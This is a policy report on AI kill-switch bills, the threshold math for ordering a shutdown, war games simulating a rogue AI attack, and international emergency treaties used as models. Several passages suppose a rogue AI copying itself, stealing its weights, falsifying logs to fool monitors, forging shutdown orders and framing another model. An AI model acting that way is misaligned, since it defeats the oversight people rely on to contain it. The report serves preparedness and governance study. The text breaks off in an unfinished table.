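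Supporters of a kill switch sought to amend Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the government rejected calls for such a switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The article's headline quotes the objection that superintelligent systems created in the United States would prevail anyway. A British switch could help with a copy of an AI in a British data centre, where American officials have no authority, though it couldn't stop one running in Virginia. As introduced in 2025, the bill gave ministers the power to direct regulated companies, including operators of large data centres, when a threat to their systems endangered national security. This power might cover some rogue AI incidents without the amendment.

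The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale danger. That threshold is vague, but it is at least stated. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines for defying an order under the Kill Switch Act.

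The Commission's powers extend to American companies that offer models in Europe. But they concern what a company puts on the European market, so a developer could withdraw its model from Europe and keep running it in Texas. An escaped copy isn't on the market either. The procedure also relies on evaluations and talks with the company, which suit a months-long dispute better than an AI that can copy itself in an hour.

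| Measure | Emergency power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Homeland security secretary orders a company to slow or stop its AI | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Companies decide whether to use their own switches | Not law; fast-track attempt failed in September |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Commerce secretary suspends or restricts development | Not law |
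| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | New department orders systems disconnected or disabled | In committee |
| California's SB 53 | None; companies report incidents | In force |
| Kill-switch amendment (UK) | Emergency shutdown | Government rejected calls for a switch in September |
| AI Act (EU) | Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls a model | In force; Commission enforcement began in August |

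Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. The new House will have at least 259 Democrats and the new Senate 56 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That should help the bill, but President Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto" (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Trump prefers "self-policing" by the industry, and the accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

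### How likely the danger has to be

Whoever holds the power will have to decide how much evidence is enough. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, warns that people may have to make the decision before they have all the information, according to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* A simple formula helps to show what the decision depends on. A shutdown is worth ordering if

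p × e × H > C

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, *e* is the share of the harm that the shutdown would prevent, *H* is the harm if nobody acts, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose that a rogue AI would cause $500 billion of harm, that a shutdown would prevent half of it, and that the shutdown would cost $5 billion. The lowest probability that justifies the order is then

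$5 billion ÷ (0.5 × $500 billion) = 2%

The threshold rises with the cost of the measure and falls with its effectiveness. This table keeps the harm at $500 billion:

| Cost of the measure | Threshold if it prevents half the harm | Threshold if it prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.2% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 2% | 10% |
| $25 billion | 10% | 50% |
| $50 billion | 20% | 100% |

Stopping one company's model might belong near the top of the table, and cutting a large economy off the internet near the bottom. Officials could therefore reasonably order the model stopped on evidence far too weak to justify cutting off the economy.

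A shutdown becomes less effective once copies escape, and the share of copies it stops can overstate the harm it prevents. If an order removed half the copies of an AI that doubled every three days, the AI would return to its earlier numbers in three days. Unless responders used those days to find the remaining copies, the order would have prevented far less than half the harm.

Preparation makes a shutdown cheaper, which lowers the probability needed to justify one. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that businesses without a backup could suddenly lose a model they depend on. If backup models cut the cost in the first example from $5 billion to $1 billion, a probability of 0.4% would justify the order.

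Officials can often wait for better evidence, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose six more hours would settle whether the alarm was true, but a shutdown would by then prevent only 30% of the harm. If the alarm has a 2% probability of being true, acting now has an expected net benefit of zero, while waiting is worth $2.9 billion because officials avoid the cost of a false alarm. At 10%, acting now is worth $20 billion and waiting $14.5 billion. The two options are equal at about 4.8%, and above that acting now is better. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the evidence will improve quickly enough to make up for the AI's further spread.

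The formula also shows a weakness in the Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, which measures past harm, while a shutdown can prevent only future harm. If an AI did $100 million of damage through a single error that its developer had already fixed, a shutdown would achieve little. An AI that had just stolen its own weights might be far more dangerous, even if it had done no damage yet. The bill's other triggers partly make up for this, since they don't require harm.

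### When the decision-maker doesn't bear the harm

A government that counts only its own gains and losses will use the wrong threshold. If the United States paid the whole $5 billion for a shutdown but would suffer only a quarter of the $500 billion in harm, its threshold would rise from 2% to 8%:

$5 billion ÷ (0.5 × $125 billion) = 8%

For a small country that expected to suffer 1% of the harm, the result would be 200%, so it would never order the shutdown out of self-interest, even if it knew the alarm was true.

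The opposite can happen when most of a model's users are abroad. If other countries bore $4 billion of the $5 billion cost, the American threshold would drop to 1.6%, and the United States would act slightly too readily. The June controls were aimed at foreigners, although American users lost access too. If each country's share of the cost equaled its share of the harm, the shares would cancel out and every country's threshold would be 2%.

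Companies have a similar problem, which counts against leaving the decision to them, as Kennedy's bill would. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion in lost business, and the developer expects that if it does nothing, it will pay for only $10 billion of the harm. If the shutdown prevents half the harm, the developer's threshold for ordering it is a 20% probability that the threat is real. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. A company usually knows its own systems better than the government does, so it may estimate the probability more accurately but still demand too much certainty before acting.

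### False alarms

A 2% threshold means accepting many false alarms. If officials issued 50 orders, each with exactly a 2% chance of being correct, they should expect about 49 to be mistaken. At $5 billion each, the 50 orders would cost $250 billion, equal to the harm the one correct order would prevent. Even so, a secretary who had wrongly shut down a popular model three times might not dare to do it again.

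Even a good detector's alarms are also unreliable when real cases are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 suspicious incidents is a real loss of control, and a monitoring system catches 90% of the real cases but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. An alarm from this system has only about a 0.9% chance of being correct. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 45%.

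This makes a second source of evidence very valuable, as long as it is independent. An AI that falsifies a company's logs can fool two monitors that both read them. Records from another company's server would be better, and Hugging Face's records helped to identify the attackers in July. However, such a server may be abroad.

Several failures close together could result from a spreading AI or from coincidence, so on their own they do not necessarily show an attack. In November 2026, outages and disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of one another. The Trump administration says the incidents were not linked, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that officials had investigated them, according to Giella. Clayton is one of the two officials the secretary would have to consult under the Kill Switch Act.

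### Misuse and attacks on the switch

A power broad enough to stop an unfamiliar kind of AI is also easy to abuse. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identified as likely to break the law or even the service's own terms, and an emergency order could include such suspensions. Almost any misbehaving agent could provide the incident needed for an order, so a government might use such an incident as a pretext to cut off a newspaper or a political opponent.

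The proportionality requirement, the report to Congress and the appeals court would all make it harder to abuse the power to order a shutdown. But every official involved in the decision belongs to the same administration, and freedom-of-information laws would not cover non-public information from the companies. Having orders expire after a few days unless a judge renewed them would reduce the risk of abuse without delaying the first response.

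Criminals or foreign governments might forge a shutdown order, or steal the credentials a developer uses to carry one out, to disable a service that hospitals and banks rely on. A rogue AI might use the same methods against a model that was helping responders, or plant evidence that the helpful model was the one out of control. Companies would therefore need to confirm orders without relying on systems the AI might have entered, for example through a call between people who already know each other. A company would probably not have such a contact in a foreign government unless someone had arranged it beforehand.

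## A war game of a rogue AI attack

In spring 2025, RAND began asking groups of American officials and analysts to advise an imaginary president during a worldwide cyberattack. The groups learned only halfway through that the attacker was a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of this exercise, called Robot Insurgency. Participants in all four wanted China's help against the AI, but some responses they discussed before learning who was attacking would have made that help much harder to get.

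### Who took part

Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario took place in late 2025 or early 2026, in a world otherwise much like the real one.

Fifty people took part over two months, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The first three sessions had 39 participants in total, including six officials, and the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts. RAND invited officials from the intelligence agencies and the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce. The report's text implies that every session included someone who had held a senior post, but its count shows nobody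 of that rank in the third.

Smith and colleagues don't say how many people supported each option. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts picked out the issues that decisions seemed to depend on. The report's most solid evidence is therefore whether a subject came up in one, two or all four sessions. Much of the rest is inference. For example, participants asked which machines they could switch off, and the analysts took this to mean that the government needs to know which machines are in use across the country.

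### An attack from an unknown source

The first turn began after an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power supplies. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence report described similar attacks worldwide, but nobody knew who was behind them.

All four groups discussed who was responsible, because they favoured very different responses to each suspect.

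| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces around Taiwan while asking China to cooperate closely against an AI.

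Fear of further attacks made participants more willing to act aggressively. This is dangerous because a government that expects another attack tomorrow has a reason to act before it knows who is responsible. Smith and colleagues don't say whether any group settled on the wrong culprit or recommended striking China, so the sessions show that the danger exists but not how often officials would act too soon.

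Participants suggested some measures that seemed sensible whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government can do most of this at home, but copies of an AI in other countries would keep running and spreading.

The groups also considered switching off robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale, but they doubted that the United States could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they used the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. A targeted shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, including some abroad, because many of the robots might be imported. Some participants wanted physical off switches, since a software command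 might not work on a compromised machine. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

### An attack by AI agents

The second turn was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had since spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using EMP weapons. Vermeer, a co-author of the exercise report, examined EMP weapons in his own study and expects them not to work reliably. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. One reason for their pessimism is that, in the script, the agents had already spread around the world by the time anyone identified them. The sessions therefore offer little evidence about how well officials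 would do against an AI that had made only a few copies.

Participants said the government lacked several things it would need:

- It had no quick way to study an unfamiliar AI, work out who owned it, or tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Most of the expertise was in private companies, and the evidence was on networks that belonged to others.
- It had no detailed plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down.
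- Finance, food supply and health care needed backup systems in case the AI had damaged the existing ones beyond repair.

In all four sessions, participants proposed responses that would require extensive coordination with companies, foreign partners and civil society. But participants in only one session pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The other groups' plans therefore had a serious gap, because asking an ally for help is useless if the ally can't tell whether the request is genuine.

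At least some people in every session also expected to need AI for defence and wanted a plan to keep developing it during the attack. This would complicate a general shutdown of AI systems. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but couldn't agree whether civilians should destroy potentially dangerous robots, some of which responders might need.

### Turning to allies and China

Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, participants in all four sessions said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, but they expected it to be hard to arrange in the time available. They therefore wanted plans for quickly contacting other governments and a *back channel* to China, a discreet line of communication between officials. The two sides would set it up before a crisis so that both already knew about the threat when they had to coordinate.

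Participants also worried that China or another state might exploit the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. Deterrence could easily conflict with cooperation. If the United States sent more ships to the western Pacific as a warning, Chinese leaders might suspect that the American request to disconnect their networks was part of an attack. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted both deterrence and cooperation, but not how they would have reconciled them.

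Support for cooperation is one of the stronger findings because it came up in every session, including the one made up entirely of officials. But it shows only what Americans would want from China. Nobody played the Chinese government or an ally, so nobody could refuse a request, ask for something in return or delay an answer. Participants also didn't have to decide which secret evidence to show China or explain to voters why they were working with a rival.

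### Convincing another government

The exercise told participants that an AI was responsible, which skipped the difficult step of working that out. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days from the start of the attack to identify whose agents had carried it out, even though both were American companies with no reason to suspect each other of an act of war.

A government that has identified a rogue AI still has to persuade others. American and Chinese AI experts role-played this problem in an unofficial dialogue, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In the scenario, one imaginary country's weapon hit another country's plane and killed the pilot. The first country then had to show that it had not intended the attack and that an algorithm was at fault. An official familiar with the discussion said the participants quickly recognised that, between rivals like the United States and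 China, "nobody's going to believe either side".

This is one person's account of a single role-play about a weapon, but the same problem would arise with a rogue AI. If the United States gave China records from American computers, Chinese officials might suspect that the US government or the AI had forged them. They would have more reason to believe matching traces that they found on their own machines. But China would first have to be willing to search its networks, and perhaps to admit that someone had broken into them.

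The two governments might be able to take some joint steps before they agreed on who was responsible. For example, the United States could send China the addresses of Chinese servers that were attacking American hospitals and ask it to isolate them. China could agree without accepting the American explanation, and isolating the servers would help whether the attacker was an AI or a criminal group. The request would be less useful if the Chinese government was behind the attack, but the United States would lose little by making it.

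*Responding to the Unknown*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes another exercise with an attribution problem. Its scenario involved a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The intelligence was ambiguous, and participants later saw signs of foreign interference. A real government could also face both loss of control and foreign interference, since a foreign state might exploit an AI's escape without having caused it.

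### How much a two-hour game can show

RAND ran only four sessions of Robot Insurgency and made small changes between them, so the groups didn't face exactly the same problem. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten sessions with 119 participants on a different scenario, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic.

The participants' choices also had no real consequences. Someone who recommended isolating a data centre didn't have to explain the decision to a hospital that relied on the centre. Real officials might be more cautious about such measures, or so frightened that they took greater risks. Girven, one of the organisers, writes that the series is meant for preparedness, not prediction. The sessions are better evidence of which questions officials would struggle to answer than of what they would decide.

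For a more informative test, Smith and colleagues suggest that future sessions might let some participants identify the attacker quickly, and that RAND might give others a ready-made response plan to criticise. If groups with a prepared channel to China contained the AI sooner than groups without one, that would be some evidence that preparation helps, though the result would depend on how the designers had China respond.

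### Exercises in 2026

Several exercises in 2026 involved more countries, but none with published results appears to have had governments respond together to a rogue AI. In May, UNICC (2026), which provides computing services to the United Nations, ran a simulation for staff of international organisations, but the scenario was a cyber crisis in which AI sped up the threats and the decisions.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with a fictional AI model that the government had funded. In the second turn, another company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lacked the influence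 over this company that it had over the first developer.

The European officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They had to rely on the developer's assessment of its model. They needed international cooperation but found negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun, so they wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They also discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Narrow sharing protects secrets, but it could leave a country hosting copies of the rogue AI without the information it needs to find them.

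Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series describes seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited public anger about AI and then attacked AI facilities in the United States. Players again struggled to identify the attacker in time and found that the United States and its allies lacked ways to identify it together. Because China was the enemy, the games support preparing with allies but provide little evidence about working with China.

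Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications or power supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios. The exercises also cover how to inform Congress after a major incident. OpenAI says it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable.

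The exercise with the widest international participation took place in the Chinese city of Dalian on 24 August 2026. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), which brings together officials, businesspeople and academics, ran it alongside a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. PECC divided about 40 participants from a dozen economies into a North Pacific and a South Pacific group, using a format first tried in July alongside a United Nations meeting on AI governance (PECC, 2026). Over three rounds, the groups dealt with an AI-related disruption to shipping and trade.

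After each round, participants individually recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. Luo and Miailhe (2026), who represent two of PECC's member committees, report that worry and expected damage rose sharply from the second round, while understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. They conclude that arrangements that start only after someone confirms the cause will come too late. These ratings are more direct evidence than RAND's notes, but Luo and Miailhe don't give the scores.

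Cooperation across borders was "improvised and delayed" because participants had no agreed channel. Both groups asked for one that would connect technical staff with trade officials. In its PECC briefing to APEC, the council added that participants differed greatly in their ability to detect and respond to an incident. A shared channel would therefore help less if a country on it couldn't detect an incident.

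Participants in the Dalian exercise were slow to cooperate, even though its scenario was politically easier to handle than a rogue AI would be. The scenario named no AI provider, and the disruption came from interactions between systems that were each doing what their operators intended. No government had to admit that a company under its jurisdiction had lost control of a dangerous model, or persuade a rival that it hadn't launched an attack.

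## Standing arrangements for joint emergency action in other fields

Participants in the Dalian exercise had to improvise because they had no agreed way to work together. Governments have standing arrangements for some other cross-border emergencies, including nuclear accidents, epidemics, oil spills and oil shortages. Space agencies have one for supplying satellite images after disasters.

States commit to very different things under these arrangements. Under a *duty to notify*, a state must tell others about a danger. Under a *promise to assist*, it agrees to consider requests for help. It can also give *advance permission* for another state to act against property under its authority, or commit to *joint physical action*, in which several states take practical steps at the same time. Stopping a rogue AI with copies in several countries would depend mostly on joint physical action, which,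 of these arrangements, only the oil-shortage agreement requires.

The table shows how long each arrangement took, counting from the event that led to it.

| Arrangement | What led to it | Time to agreement | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions (1986) | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months | 6 months (notification), 10 months (assistance) |
| International Health Regulations (2005 revision) | SARS, from November 2002 | 2½ years | 4 years 7 months |
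| Intervention Convention (1969) | *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, March 1967 | 2 years 8 months | Just over 8 years |
| International Energy Agency agreement (1974) | Arab oil embargo, October 1973 | 13 months | 2 years 3 months, but states applied it provisionally from the start |
| Space and Major Disasters Charter (2000) | No single disaster; a UN conference in July 1999 | 11 months | 11 months; in operation after 16 |

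The nuclear conventions were quick partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published guidelines on both subjects. Each convention also needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. The Intervention Convention needed fifteen, and it took more than five years to get them.

### Telling other states about a danger

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a worker set off a radiation alarm at a nuclear plant in Sweden. The Soviet Union publicly admitted the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

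The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any countries that may be affected, then promptly send details such as the location, the likely cause and the expected course of the release. Each party keeps a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

The duty applies even if a release is only likely, as long as it could matter for safety in another country. This is a better trigger for emergency action than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow an order only after an incident has occurred.

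The convention also covers accidents at private companies, but a government can report only the accidents it knows about. If a treaty on AI had the same rule, the United States couldn't notify anyone until the developer had told American officials. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to file most reports. An AI that doubled every three days would multiply 32-fold in that time, so countries would also need much faster reporting rules for their own companies.

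No one can force a state to report an accident. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if it remains unsettled after a year, and states may opt out of both procedures when they join. The convention does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, so reporting them is voluntary.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in reactors. The evidence suggested that it came from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state reported a release. The levels in Europe were too low to threaten health, so Russia might have had no duty to report a release even if the plant was responsible.

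After Chernobyl and again in 2017, other countries detected the radiation with their own instruments. Copies of an escaped AI would be harder to detect, so a government that kept quiet about the escape would be less likely to be found out.

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, bind more than 190 states and have a more precise rule. The first version, from 1969, covered six diseases, and by 1981 WHO's members had cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). In 1995, the members called for a broader version.

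They had still not finished it when SARS, a new lung disease, began to spread in southern China in November 2002. China told WHO about the outbreak in February 2003. The regulations didn't require it to report the disease at all, because SARS wasn't on the list.

The 2005 revision replaced the list with a general test. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. A few diseases, including SARS, always require notification.

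A similar test could work for AI because officials can answer such questions before they know the cause, which participants in the Dalian exercise struggled to identify.

Article 6 of the regulations gives a state 24 hours from its assessment of an event to notify WHO, so a slow assessment can delay the warning without breaking the deadline. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the state concerned then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

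On 31 December 2019, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization's (WHO) office in China found a public statement by Wuhan health authorities about a group of pneumonia cases. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received it on 3 January. Its director-general declared an international emergency on 30 January. He didn't need China's consent, but the declaration only allowed him to issue recommendations, which states could ignore.

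A government that reports quickly may also suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that discovered an escaped AI might delay reporting it if it expected other countries to block its networks or stop buying its companies' models.

In June 2024, WHO's members amended the regulations again. They added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate funding, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. WHO also gained a role in helping countries get medical products. However, *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes WHO's authority to do this as limited.

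The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect for most states in September 2025. States that couldn't fully adjust their own laws had until 19 March 2026 to declare this, according to a letter from WHO (2024). The US State Department initially welcomed the amendments and said they respected national sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. But in July 2025, under a new president, the United States rejected them as a threat to its sovereignty.

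### Promising to help

Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state can ask any other party for help, even if the accident happened outside its own territory. The other party must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to refuse.

The convention is still useful because it settles legal questions that could otherwise delay a willing helper. The state that asked for help directs the work on its territory unless the two states agree otherwise. The convention gives the foreign staff immunity from that state's courts and deals with claims for damage they cause, though states can opt out of these rules when they join. Parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send.

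Suppose a rogue AI is running on a Finnish hospital's servers, and Finland asks for American engineers who know the model. The engineers may have to erase disks that also hold patient records. Rules like these would settle in advance who was in charge and that Finland would handle any claim from the hospital. Otherwise, lawyers might spend the first day working this out.

States have used the nuclear convention several times. Brazil asked for help in 1987 after scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and Georgia did so after three men found abandoned radioactive sources in a forest in 2001.

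The arrangement relies on the requesting state controlling the site, a weakness that the war in Ukraine exposed. The IAEA has coordinated deliveries of equipment to Ukraine since Russia invaded in 2022. But Ukraine couldn't direct helpers at its Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after Russian forces seized it that March. A government that had lost control of a data centre would have a similar problem.

The International Charter Space and Major Disasters is a narrower promise to assist. After a UN conference recommended a worldwide system for managing disasters, the European and French space agencies proposed that satellite operators supply free images to rescue services. The two agencies signed the Charter in June 2000.

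An authorised organisation, such as a civil protection agency, can request satellite images at any time. Under the *Text of the Charter* (2000), members keep a current list of available satellites and write plans for each type of crisis. They promise only their "best endeavours", exchange no money and can leave with 180 days' notice. Requesting organisations must confirm that nobody will sue if the help fails.

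This voluntary system has the best record of the five arrangements. Members had responded to more than 50 disasters by June 2004, according to Times Higher Education (2004). The total later reached 943, in 136 countries, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025). In one recent year, the first image taken after the disaster arrived within two hours in 90% of cases. The agency doesn't say when it starts counting, so the two-hour figure may not include the wait for a satellite to pass overhead. Members used the Charter again after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025.

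Access was a weakness in the early years because a country without a member agency needed a partner to make the request. In 2012, members let other countries make requests directly, and 87 countries now have an organisation authorised to do so. The Charter covers natural disasters and technological accidents but not wars.

The 17 members of the International Charter Space and Major Disasters include American, Russian, Chinese and Indian agencies. They can cooperate fairly easily because each keeps control of its own satellites, and supplying pictures of a flood costs little. Cloud companies might accept a similar arrangement, in which an authorised body in any country could ask them to search their records for signs of a particular AI. Switching off a paying customer would cost them more than a search and carry a greater risk of a mistake.

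### Acting against a foreign ship

The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969) gives coastal states advance permission to take necessary measures against a foreign ship on the high seas when an accident at sea puts them in grave and imminent danger of major oil pollution. Britain had no such treaty permission when its aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967.

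The coastal state normally has to consult the *flag state*, where the ship is registered, and notify owners and others whose interests may suffer. It can also consult independent experts from the shipping organisation's list. In extreme urgency, it may act first and tell the flag state and affected parties afterwards. This exception would probably be the normal case for a rogue AI, because the AI could make another copy of itself while officials were consulting.

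Under the convention, any measure must be proportionate. States must consider how likely and how large the damage would be without it, how likely it is to work, and how much damage it would itself cause. The formula for ordering an AI shutdown uses almost the same quantities, so a treaty on AI could use a test that states have already accepted for ships.

A coastal state that follows these rules acts lawfully, so it doesn't need the plea of necessity. It owes compensation only for damage caused by measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary. If negotiations over a claim fail, the other side can demand conciliation and then arbitration. Unlike the plea, the convention doesn't exclude a state that helped cause the accident.

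Governments seem to have rarely invoked the convention, perhaps because shipowners often cooperate once a state is ready to act. But permission to intervene doesn't help a state that learns of the danger too late. In March 1978, the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering off Brittany. Its captain and the captain of a rescue tug argued over contract terms, and the French authorities didn't realise in time how serious the situation was. The ship ran aground that evening and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil.

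A state can also protect itself at others' expense. In November 2002, Spain ordered the damaged tanker *Prestige* away from its coast. The ship broke apart six days after it first got into trouble, and its oil polluted the coasts of Spain and France. Similarly, a government that forced a rogue AI off servers in one country might drive it to servers in another.

States extended the idea to substances other than oil in a 1973 protocol. A separate convention, in force since 2015, also lets coastal states remove dangerous shipwrecks outside their territorial waters.

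A treaty that let foreign officials delete programs on servers would require states to concede much more than the 1969 convention does. The convention applies on the high seas, which belong to no state, while a server in Finland is on Finnish territory. It also excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. An AI treaty with similar exceptions would not cover military and government data centres, where some of the most capable models might run.

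States might accept a narrower permission. For example, Finland could agree that American officials may stop one identified program on a commercial server if the Finnish contact point hasn't replied within an hour. Finland would still have to trust those officials to delete only that program.

### Sharing oil in a shortage

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut production and stopped selling oil to the United States and some other countries that supported Israel. Importing countries competed for what was left, which helped drive up prices. The United States called a conference in Washington in February 1974, and that November sixteen countries signed an agreement creating the International Energy Agency (IEA). France and Norway had attended the conference but didn't sign, according to a note to the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1975) in a legal journal. France joined the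 IEA in 1992.

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, in the current text published on Likumi.lv, requires each member to hold reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports and to keep a plan for cutting consumption. If the members together lose at least 7% of their normal supply, each must cut consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil. At a loss of 12%, the required cut rises to 10%.

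Suppose the members normally use 40 million barrels a day and lose 5 million. Each cuts its consumption by 10%, which saves 4 million, and the remaining 1 million comes from reserves. A country that normally uses 2 million barrels a day may then use 1.8 million. If it holds a tenth of the members' total required reserves, it must draw 100,000 barrels a day from them and is entitled to 1.7 million from production and imports. If it can get only 1.2 million, other members have to supply the other 500,000.

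Under the agreement, the measures also go ahead unless the governing board votes against them. The board meets after IEA staff report that the threshold has been reached and a committee checks the data. In a shortage affecting the whole group, blocking the measures takes at least 23 of the 30 countries listed in the 2022 version, and those countries must also hold enough votes weighted by oil use. No single country, not even the United States, can block the measures alone.

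The committee and board have up to eight days for these steps, and members then have 15 days to carry out the measures. The obligation is legally binding, but the IEA can't seize a member's oil.

Members also prepared their own laws. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* gives the government powers to meet its obligations. A US law titled *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program* allows rules for sharing oil to take effect only after the international measures have started. States could similarly pass laws that give them powers to shut down AI, to be used only after a joint trigger.

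As far as the public record shows, the IEA's members have never activated the oil-sharing system. During the Iranian revolution of 1979, the group's supply losses stayed below the 7% threshold, but oil prices more than doubled. The threshold measured lost supply, while much of the harm came from panic buying and higher prices. The IEA then developed a more flexible approach, in which members agree to release oil from their reserves together, and they have done this six times.

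The largest release of oil reserves by members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) followed the start of the war in Iran on 28 February 2026, which cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz by more than 90%. Eleven days later, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, according to the IEA (2026). That is about 20 days of the strait's normal oil traffic. Members had released 183 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

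The IEA reported in an update that members in Asia and Oceania planned to make their oil available immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas planned to start at the end of March. About 330 million barrels had reached the market by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). In November, the agency expected the total to reach about 420 million by the end of February 2027, nearly a year after the decision, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer*.

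The long crisis also strained relations between members. In October, the United States pressed for further releases while European officials questioned the timing, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Sada Elbalad's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية تلوح بالسحب من مخزونات النفط الإستراتيجية*. Occhino (2026) reports in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that a federal watchdog warned that the US oil reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size.

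The 2026 oil release is good evidence that governments can take physical action together when they have prepared for it. The governments involved already had the oil, the legal powers and an organisation to bring them together. But they took 11 days to agree, even though they were mostly allies and could all see the cause.

### Which duties an AI shutdown would need

The table compares who can start each arrangement and what other states then have to do.

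| Arrangement | Kind of duty | Who can start it | What others must do, and how soon | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
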